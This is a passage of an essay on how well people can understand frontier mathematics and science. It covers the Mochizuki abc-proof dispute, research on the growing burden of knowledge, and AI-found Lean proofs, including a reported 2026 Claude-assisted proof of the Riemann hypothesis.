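| 1 + 80 = 81 | 2, 3, 5 | 30 | 1.29 |
| 1 + 728 = 729 | 2, 3, 7, 13 | 546 | 1.05 |
| 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343 | 2, 3, 23, 109 | 15,042 | 1.63 |

Infinitely many triples have a quality above 1. The number 9ⁿ − 1 is always divisible by 8, and the radical includes only one of those three factors of 2, so 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ gives such a triple for every *n*. The conjecture is that only finitely many triples have a quality above any fixed number greater than 1, such as 1.01.

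This would have large consequences. For example, suppose *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ, which Fermat's Last Theorem rules out when *n* is greater than 2. The radical is at most *xyz*, which is less than *z*³, so the quality is more than *n*/3. When *n* is 4 or more, the quality is therefore more than 4/3, and the abc conjecture would allow only finitely many such triples across all these values of *n*.

### Five hundred pages in a new language

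In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, with a proof of the abc conjecture. The proof relied on a theory he had developed himself, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Number theorists who tried to read the papers found objects they had never heard of, such as "anabelioids" and "NF-Hodge theaters". Mochizuki answered questions by e-mail but would not summarize the central idea. Minhyong Kim of Oxford, quoted in Science News, compared asking for such a summary to asking a poet what a poem means.

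At a workshop in Oxford in December 2015, two of Mochizuki's colleagues presented much of the proof and he answered questions over Skype. Scientific American's *Biggest Mystery in Mathematics in Limbo after Cryptic Meeting* reports that a lecture by Kiran Kedlaya made one important step clear, but many participants found the later lectures indigestible. The number theorist Jakob Stix said, "I sense that nobody really understands the proof." Scientific American's *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come* reports that by a second workshop in July 2016, about ten mathematicians were studying it seriously, up from three. One participant could follow many of the individual arguments but found the overall strategy "totally elusive".

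*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified account of that strategy. Raising numbers to a power respects multiplication but not addition. For instance, (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25 while 2² + 3² is 13. Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and links them by raising numbers to a power, so they share multiplication but not addition. He holds that an algorithm can then recover enough of the addition in both copies to compare the sizes of their numbers.

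He measures size by a logarithm called the height, *h*, so raising a number to the power *N* multiplies its height by *N*. If the comparison shows that *Nh* exceeds *h* by no more than a small error *E*, then

*Nh* ≤ *h* + *E*, and so *h* ≤ *E* / (*N* − 1).

In the full theory, *h* belongs to a curve built from *a*, *b* and *c*, and a limit on *h* leads to a limit on *c*. The argument works only if *E* stays small. In the third paper, Mochizuki derives the crucial comparison, Corollary 3.12, from Theorem 3.11.

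### The objection to Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 Stix and Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal later that year, visited Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. They then wrote a report arguing that the derivation of Corollary 3.12 fails. They simplified the theory by treating its many copies of the same object as one. Following the comparisons around a loop then changed the scale, and correcting for this required a very large error term. In the simplified version above, *E* would have to be as large as (*N* − 1)*h*, and the result would reduce to *h* ≤ *h*.

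Mochizuki replied that the copies must stay distinct and that Scholze and Stix had refuted a different theory. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), he adds that their manuscript never went through peer review and contains no proof that their simplified version is equivalent to his. This is a fair criticism of their claim that the strategy cannot work, but it does not fill the gap, because the person who announces a proof has to justify each step.

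The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal that Mochizuki's own institute runs and where he was chief editor. Fesenko, who supports the theory, defends the choice in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*. He points out that specially appointed editors made the decision, and he estimates that 90% of experts in the relevant field work in Japan. Mochizuki says that quite a number of mathematicians understand the theory and have verified it countless times. Scholze still rejected the proof after it was published.

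Kirti Joshi thinks both sides are wrong. Mochizuki's argument compares many versions of the same arithmetic structure. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Joshi says that Mochizuki never properly showed that more than one version exists. He says that Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that there could not be many versions, and that Joshi's own work supplies them. Neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts Joshi's repair. Peter Woit of Columbia University, who has followed the dispute on his blog, writes in *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025) that all the experts he asked were pessimistic about it.

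The same post discusses a report that James Douglas Boyd published in September 2025 after long conversations with Mochizuki. Boyd shares Scholze and Stix's concerns. In a comment on the post, he compares Mochizuki's use of separate copies to typing the two sides of a faulty equation into different computers so that neither displays an error message. He still hopes that other mathematicians will find uses for some of the theory's geometry. Mochizuki called the report irresponsible amateur journalism and said that in their interviews Boyd had expressed the opposite view of Scholze and Stix.

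### Attempts to settle the dispute with Lean

Two groups have tried to put the disputed step into Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. One is Project LANA, which began preparing in 2023 and went public in March 2026. Two of its leaders, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had already led the formalization of a difficult theorem of Scholze's, which took their team a year and a half. Scholze said he had been unable to keep all the theorem's objects in his "RAM" while he was looking for the proof, so even he had trouble surveying it.

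LANA also includes Kedlaya and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's who spent more than a year teaching the theory to the others. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Topaz says the team kept reaching the same point from different directions and could not get past it. Hoshi regrets that many members still feel there is an "insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. Kedlaya thinks the contradiction Scholze and Stix described came from a miscommunication.

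Project LANA (2026) identified the missing piece in an interim report in July. Mochizuki's argument constructs something in two ways, and the team has no proof that the two constructions are compatible, though it calls the required compatibility "not manifestly false". The team agrees with Scholze and Stix that their loop of comparisons would ruin the proof, but does not think the argument needs that loop. According to ZEN Mathematics Center's *“Project LANA” Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the project is still suspending judgment on whether there is a real gap or its members have not understood deeply enough. Woit draws a firmer conclusion in *Various and Sundry* (2026). He thinks that LANA found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had pointed, and that the journal therefore published an incomplete proof.

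Mochizuki has started his own formalization. In his 2026 progress report, he values Lean more for communicating the theory than for verifying it. He considers the logic of the disputed part simple, and says that other mathematicians refuse to believe something so simple could prove the abc conjecture. His group has written skeletal code for the final part of the step to Corollary 3.12, which he says records its logic in a form nobody can deny. But as of April 2026 the code was not ready for release. Skeletal code also omits details, and Lean will accept an argument that takes the disputed point as an assumption. As Topaz says, only people can judge whether the definitions and statements are the right ones.

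### A difficult concept or a missing step

Lean could settle this dispute only if someone produced a complete formal version of Mochizuki's argument, which would show that it works. If nobody does, he can always say that the people who tried did not understand the theory, as Timothy Chow points out in a comment on Woit's 2025 post. A different proof, such as the one that Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports from Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and a colleague, would still leave open whether Mochizuki's argument is sound.

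If unfamiliar concepts were the main obstacle in this dispute, study should gradually reduce the confusion, and at first it did. In 2012 readers were lost among the definitions, but the LANA team can now explain most of the relevant structures and say precisely which statement it cannot prove. Scholze and Stix had trouble at the same corollary, though they described the problem differently. This history suggests a missing step more than a general failure to understand, although the team could still lack a concept needed at that point.

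Other difficult proofs spread much faster. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, in terse papers full of new ideas, and by 2006 three teams had written out the details. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. When a referee found a gap, Wiles acknowledged it and repaired it with Richard Taylor the following year. Mochizuki's theory may simply be harder, so these cases don't prove that he is wrong. But after more than a year of teaching by someone who says he understands the argument, a team of specialists should probably have been able to reconstruct one step that Mochizuki calls simple.

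Mochizuki might have an insight that he cannot put into words, like a radiologist who senses that a mammogram looks bad. In medicine such an impression can be useful without an explanation, because doctors can check it against what happens to the patient. In mathematics it can help someone find a proof, but it cannot replace a step in one. If Mochizuki is convinced of the compatibility but cannot state the reason for it, he may have a concept that others lack and still not have a proof.

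The evidence therefore suggests that the argument has a gap, though perhaps somebody could fill it. The dispute is a poor example of a concept beyond human reach, because if the argument has a gap, there may be no further concept for outsiders to grasp, and if Mochizuki is right, several people have already grasped it. A finished Lean proof would give number theorists the reliability that Hales values, but they would still need someone to explain the argument before they had the understanding that Thurston wanted.

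## The growing distance between research frontiers and lay understanding

Every scientist relies on results they have never checked, because learning enough to check them would take years. One cause is what economists call the burden of knowledge: the more a field has discovered, the more a newcomer has to learn before adding to it. A growing burden would move the frontier further from laypeople, and from scientists in neighbouring fields, even if human brains stayed the same.

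### Jones's model

Isaac Newton wrote in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. The economist Benjamin Jones adds, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), that a person must first climb onto their shoulders, and the climb gets harder as knowledge grows. One of his examples is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who had that expertise.

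In simplified form, the model works like this:

1. Each field contains an amount of knowledge, *D*, which grows as technology advances.
2. A newcomer chooses what share of the field to cover. This share is their breadth, *b*, and they have to learn *b* × *D*.
3. Broader knowledge gives a person more ideas but costs more to acquire, so they stop when further study would no longer pay.
4. Carrying out an idea takes knowledge of the whole field. The smallest possible team is therefore 1/*b*, rounded up.

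Suppose everything in a field takes ten years to learn, and newcomers study for five. Each covers half the field, so two people can carry out an idea together. If the field then doubles in size and newcomers study for six years, they start work a year later, each covers only 6/20 of the field, or 30%, and a team needs four people. In the model, people specialize more only if knowledge grows faster than the amount they are willing to learn.

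The model also predicts that people in different fields will study for about the same length of time. If one field offered the same rewards for less study, more people would enter it and compete for the same discoveries until the advantage disappeared. People in fields with more to learn would therefore be expected to specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams, but not to start research later.

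### Inventors and Nobel laureates

Jones compared these predictions with about 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 areas of technology. Among inventors whose birth dates he could find, the age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields from one patent to the next.

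The comparison between fields also matched the prediction. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors and amusement device patents only 1.41, yet the inventors' average age at first patent was almost the same, 29.9 and 29.5. However, Jones counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 23 and 33, which keeps the averages close together.

In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) worked out how old 525 Nobel laureates were when they did their prize-winning work. The table gives the average ages.

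| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 | Increase in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

The share of physics laureates who did their prize-winning work by the age of 30 rose to a peak of 31% around 1923, when physicists were developing quantum mechanics, and later fell almost to zero. Heisenberg was 23 when he developed matrix mechanics. Two years earlier he had nearly failed his doctoral exams because he knew little about classical electromagnetism. Jones and Weinberg found the same rise and fall among both theorists and experimenters, so the unusual importance of theory at the time does not fully explain it, even though theorists tend to do their best work younger. Highly cited physics papers from these years also drew on more recent work than usual. A scientific revolution can apparently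 let researchers reach the frontier sooner for a while by making some older knowledge less necessary.

### What happened when Soviet mathematics opened up

Many other things changed during the 20th century, so these trends alone do not show that growing knowledge caused them. The end of the Soviet Union is a better test. Before 1990 the Soviet government restricted mathematicians' travel and foreign publications, and their results were little known in the West. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague told him that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

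Soviet mathematicians were far ahead in some subfields, and their work became more widely available abroad around 1990. If new knowledge makes teams grow, teams outside the Soviet Union should have grown most in those subfields, where there was suddenly most to learn. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) compared the three subfields where the Soviets had been strongest with the three where they had been weakest. Between the 20 years before 1990 and the 20 years after, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the strongest subfields and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the weakest. The difference between the two groups had been stable until 1990.

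The comparison leaves out every paper with a Soviet author, so new Soviet co-authors cannot explain the result. Mathematicians in the Soviet-strong subfields also began to cite more Soviet work and became more specialized. The number of topics they published on in five years fell by 7% relative to mathematicians in the other subfields.

But Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, as well as publishing their results. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive and more likely to move to lower-quality institutions. This tougher competition, rather than new knowledge, might have pushed people to work together. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at Japanese journals, since few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, and found the same increase in collaboration. The published version, *Understanding the Changing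 Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports the effect in countries outside the United States. New knowledge is therefore the better explanation, although Japanese mathematicians also compete for jobs abroad.

The effect is modest. Teams grew by 0.44 authors in subfields where Soviet mathematicians were strong, but they also grew by 0.29 in subfields where Soviet mathematicians were weak and there was little new Soviet mathematics to learn. So only about a third of the growth in the strong subfields can come from the sudden arrival of Soviet knowledge. The rest may come from the ordinary growth of mathematics or from something else.

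### Other reasons for late starts and large teams

Young scientists may start later because they wait longer for money. The average age at which American researchers with PhDs received their first grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004, according to *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) attributes part of this delay to specialization, but funders may also prefer people with a long record. Similarly, a longer doctorate may mean that there is more to learn, or that students are collecting credentials while they wait for scarce jobs.

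Funding is a weaker explanation in mathematics, which needs little equipment. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 mathematicians over 64 years and found that they first published in one of ten leading journals at increasingly older ages. Single-author articles also cited a growing amount of earlier work. This could partly reflect changing citation habits, but we would expect the same trend if mathematicians had more to read.

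Fashion may explain some of the growth in teams. Laboratories may now list as authors people they would once have thanked in a footnote. E-mail and cheap travel make collaboration easier, and expensive equipment gives researchers a reason to share. None of these changes explains well why individual researchers would become more specialized.

Mathematicians have become more specialized, and growth in their numbers explains only a small part of the change. A larger scientific community can support narrower specialists, just as a large town can support a shop that sells only violins. *The Specialization of Scientists*, by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, examines this effect using a database that sorts mathematical research into 63 fields. Mathematicians who started in the late 1940s published in about 3.8 of these fields over 30 years, while those who started in the late 1970s published in 2.9.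 The earlier group took 18 years on average to reach a third field, and the later group took about 30. Borjas and Doran compared 44 countries and estimated that having five times as many mathematicians would reduce the number of fields each one works in by only 0.14.

This narrowing stopped around 1990, at least in people's first ten years of work. Borjas and Doran suggest that co-authors help each other to enter new fields. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) sampled almost 48,000 articles from six fields and found that teams grew by about 37% between 2010 and 2022. The topics of each paper became slightly narrower, but the range of topics that established researchers had worked on hardly changed. If the burden is still growing, scientists now seem to deal with it mainly by working in larger teams.

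### Whether papers are becoming less disruptive

People who spend longer learning existing knowledge may be less likely to overturn it. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents were becoming less disruptive. They used a score based on later papers:

score = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

A paper's score is (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*), where *A* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of the works in its reference list, *B* is the number that cite both it and works in the list, and *C* is the number that cite only works in the list. If *A* is 6 and *B* and *C* are 2 each, the score is 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper made earlier work unnecessary. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell by more than 90% in every broad area of science examined.

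Vincent Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that much of this fall came from errors in the data. If a database has no reference list for a paper, *B* and *C* are zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Missing lists are more common for older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with missing lists, most of the decline disappeared. Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they allow for the problem. Reference lists have also grown longer, which makes it more likely that a later paper will cite both a work and something in its list. The original figure of over 90% is therefore too uncertain to be good evidence for the burden of knowledge.

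Evidence from Nobel Prizes is also inconclusive. Prizes for recent discoveries have become less common, but this could be because the committee is working through a backlog of older discoveries before the people who made them die. Clancy raises this possibility in *Science is getting harder* but doubts it, since the committee still rewards recent work when it is important enough. For example, the 2020 prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR came less than ten years after the main discoveries.

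Gaps in old records matter less when comparing teams from the same period. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) makes such a comparison and finds that teams with a larger share of beginners tend to produce more disruptive papers, across disciplines, periods and team sizes. This counts against a simple version of the burden of knowledge, in which beginners should be at a disadvantage. Beginners may benefit from having absorbed fewer old assumptions. But they may also be more common in new fields, where there is less earlier work to cite, so their inexperience may not be the cause.

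### Harder papers and simpler summaries

Scientific papers have become harder to read. Pontus Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2017) analyzed 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 in 123 journals, mostly in the life sciences and medicine. One of their measures was the Flesch Reading Ease score:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60, a level most teenagers can read. With 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word, the score falls to 12. The share of scientific abstracts that scored below zero rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in 2015. Abstracts with more authors tended to be harder to read, but readability also fell over time among papers with the same number of authors.

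Abbreviations add to the problem. Adrian Barnett and Zoe Doubleday (2020) found over a million different acronyms in the titles and abstracts of scientific articles. Of these, 79% appeared fewer than ten times, so a reader who learns one of these rare acronyms will probably never need it again.

Better writing could remove some of these obstacles, but a readability score does not measure how hard a concept is. The sentence "Every finite simple group of odd order is cyclic" scores about 66, which counts as plain English under this formula, but most adults could not say what it means. Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof of it is 255 pages long.

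AI programs can now simplify a paper in seconds. In a 2025 experiment by Theo Guidroz and colleagues at Google, more than 4,500 people read either original texts or versions simplified by a language model, then answered multiple-choice questions. Simplification raised the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points overall and by about 15 for biomedical texts. This is useful, but answering questions about a text takes less understanding than applying its ideas to a new case.

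Simplification can also change what a paper claims. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten language models produced from scientific texts. The models often turned a finding about the people in a study into a statement about people in general, and their summaries were almost five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such broad claims. Laypeople who read only the summary have little chance of noticing this.

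### How people talk about things they do not understand

People can talk about electrons even if they cannot follow a paper on them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam explained how in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech and thought of both as trees that lose their leaves. But when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because other speakers can tell the two apart and he was using the word as they do. He called this reliance on other speakers the division of linguistic labour.

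Like someone who has only heard of quantum states on the radio, Putnam could refer to elms but do little else with the concept. He could ask a gardener to plant an elm and complain if a botanist said the tree was a beech, but he could not tell elms from beeches himself, or predict which trees would catch Dutch elm disease unless someone told him which were elms.

People easily mistake familiarity with a thing for an understanding of it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of some of the devices, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, so it was not just general overconfidence. People can easily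 check whether they remember a capital, but they may mistake knowing that a toilet flushes for knowing how it works.

Relying on experts can strengthen the illusion of understanding. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows, without explaining them. People said they understood a phenomenon better when they read that scientists had explained it than when they read that scientists had not. The effect disappeared if the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. People seem to count knowledge they could look up as partly their own.

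### Trusting, using and understanding a result

Satellite navigation shows three ways a person can depend on the same piece of science. Clocks on GPS satellites run faster than clocks on the ground by about 38 microseconds a day. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time. A driver who has never heard of this trusts the position on the screen. An engineer who knows the figure can use it to correct the clocks. A physicist who understands relativity knows that weaker gravity speeds the clocks up by about 45 microseconds a day and their motion slows them by about seven. The physicist can therefore work out the correction for a different orbit, where the engineer's figure would be wrong.

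People can reasonably trust something they don't understand. A driver has good evidence that a navigation system works, because it usually leads to the right street. But when experts disagree, the driver cannot judge their arguments and can only compare their track records or ask which view most of them hold.

Scientists depend on each other in the same three ways. As Borjas and Doran point out, a mathematician who co-authors a paper on fluid mechanics may have contributed a proof without learning any physics. Some do learn the new field, since people who enter a field with co-authors are more likely to publish on it alone later, but others continue to trust the parts they did not write.

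A mathematician who publishes in three of the 63 fields of mathematics leaves 60 to other people. Mathematics therefore contains far more concepts than any one mathematician knows, although someone understands each one. Einstein made the same point about science in 1932, writing that the power of the human intellect to absorb knowledge "is and remains strictly limited". A single learner who mastered all 63 fields could be impossible for any one person to follow, even if each concept it used were familiar to some mathematician.

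## Machine-found proofs that are checked before they are understood

In November 2026 mathematicians had to deal with a proof that settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof draws on so much of mathematics that no one person could follow it. Other people confirmed within a day that it was correct, but none of them could explain why it worked, and Alpöge himself had not mastered much of the mathematics in it.

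### How Lean checks a proof

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. Take 2 + 2 = 4. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and each later number is the successor of the one before. Two rules define addition: *a* + 0 is *a*, and *a* plus the successor of *b* is the successor of *a* + *b*. The proof then goes like this:

1. By the second rule, 2 + 2 is the successor of 2 + 1.
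2. By the same rule, 2 + 1 is the successor of 2 + 0.
3. By the first rule, 2 + 0 is 2.
4. So 2 + 1 is the successor of 2, which is 3, and 2 + 2 is the successor of 3, which is 4.

The program only compares each step with the rules, so it needs no information about what addition is for or why someone chose these steps. It checks a billion-step proof the same way. A successful check shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not which of the billion steps contain the main idea.

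A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check of a proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found several bugs in the kernel in 2026. People therefore also run important proofs through checkers that other programmers wrote independently. Breitner made one that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement.

A correct proof can still prove something other than the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes a Lean statement that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases,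 the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Someone who knows the subject therefore still has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the primes are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. Bernhard Riemann linked these errors to the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. Each such point adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the ripples grow like *x* raised to some power. The hypothesis says that, apart from some harmless cases, this power is always 1/2. The error for any *x* above 2,657 is then less than

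√*x* × ln *x* / (8π),

or about 550 for a million. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The new proof confirms them all, whether or not anyone understands it.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a similar claim about primes in sequences such as the numbers ending in 7. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two programs had also confirmed that it proves the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts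 had vetted that statement earlier.

The first reports said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. A few days later, Alpöge admitted this number was a joke. He had made the text long on purpose because he could not produce anything readable anyway. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as 60,000 pages.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a much shorter version in two editions. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition passed all his checks. The table shows how long one reading would take at ten seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year.

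| Formal proof | Lines | Time for one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17 million | 24 working years |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable edition | 300,000 | 5 working months |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact edition | 76,000 | 5 working weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 18 working years |

The last row shows that a proof's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. Hales reports that Anthropic produced those 13 million lines in 11 days. But number theorists have understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, from two papers totaling about 130 pages. The papers could cite earlier work, while a Lean proof has to include whatever Mathlib lacks.

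### A readable manuscript that failed

A rival proof appeared on the same day. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been checking it for months and thought it looked good so far. The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford improving the text before anyone announced it.

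*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems within hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of these may be slips that Masullo could correct, but the group also showed that his whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Unless he can prove that step separately, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

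An expert had read this manuscript for months without rejecting it, whereas Alpöge's code was correct even though nobody had read it. Being able to read a proof this long is no longer the best evidence that it is right.

### What people have understood so far

Buzzard said soon after the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Since then, several people have tried to explain the proof, mostly with help from AI. Rubinstein's 265-page draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from a few estimates, the most important of which limits the size of a certain sum over primes and their powers. But the draft only reduces this estimate to 13 other statements, none of which it proves outright. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it still assumes.

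Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats. So if someone can construct one in which every solution of the equation is a root repeated ten times, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Stepanov used this idea to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for such systems.

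Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Using ideas from a simpler case, Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, an existing technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which needs about √*X* lifts to handle primes up to *X*, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

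The rest of the argument uses tools from many areas. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that at first look it seemed to need the full power of arithmetic geometry, which uses geometry to study equations, and of the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with symmetric functions. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the argument contains "all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

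### Whether an unintelligible derivation is a proof

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible. They say mathematicians value proofs because anyone can in principle check one without taking another person's word for the result, which requires that people can understand the argument and share it. On their view, a derivation that only a machine can follow therefore does not count as a proof.

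They are right that people who rely on Lean have to trust the programmers who wrote the checkers, for example, whereas a reader of Euclid's proof about primes doesn't have to trust anybody. But on this definition the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved, even though it would be pointless to look for a counterexample. It seems clearer to say that mathematicians have a proof but lack an explanation.

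Tao emphasizes getting that explanation. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he asks mathematicians to care less about who proves a theorem first and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing a result and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results that came out at the same time by how well digested they are. The first, about the flow of ideal fluids, has a proof people can read. The second, about fluids with friction, has a clear strategy but is roughly written. The Riemann proof ranks last.

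Understanding a machine-found proof also takes people who want to work through it. In September Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to a famous open problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests an incentive: giving good new explanations the kind of credit that proofs have earned. Mathematicians got credit for proofs because finding one usually took understanding, but AI can now produce proofs without giving anyone that understanding.

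### How quickly a machine's proof gets simpler

Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively, "likely immediately". Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it will take years to distill the ideas.

A result from October 2026 gives Alpöge's view some support. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once, where each condition involves at most three of *n* yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. OpenAI's AI refuted this with a proof that passed Lean's check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

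But that result needed only one fast method for one problem, and the Riemann proof covers far more mathematics. Its code became more than fifty times shorter in five days, though some of that reduction may just come from removing repetition. Someone still has to explain a short Lean proof, and Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones.

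An explanation may also describe a different argument from the one Lean checked. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the written version of another OpenAI proof does not match its Lean version. Readers of the new guides to the Riemann proof therefore have to check them against the Lean code.

### The search for "the right definition"

On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, again working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and several related ones. 鹭羽 (2026) counts eight results in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*. Some are effective versions of older theorems. For instance, Gerd Faltings proved in 1983 that equations of a certain kind have only finitely many solutions in fractions, but his proof gives no limit on how large the numbers in those fractions can be. An effective version gives such a limit, so a long enough search is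 sure to find every solution.

As of 8 December, Alpöge had released only the statements. Raw Story reports that each proof in the Lean files consists of the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a statement for the time being. Until he releases the proofs, nobody else can check them. The number theorist Daniel Litt expects them shortly.

Alpöge wrote that the key was finding "the right definition, at which point everything was ready". Good definitions have had this effect before. Medieval algebraists had no negative numbers, so they treated *x*² + 3*x* = 10 and *x*² = 3*x* + 10 as different types of equation and solved each by its own method. Once mathematicians had negative numbers, they could solve both with one formula. If the definition does something similar for number theory, it will be a new concept in a stronger sense than anything people have so far identified in the Riemann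 proof. Markus Buehler of MIT says that AI would then be "inventing the concepts that unlock whole families at once". Alpöge's wording doesn't make clear whether Claude or one of the two mathematicians found the definition.

### Alien concepts or familiar ones in a long chain

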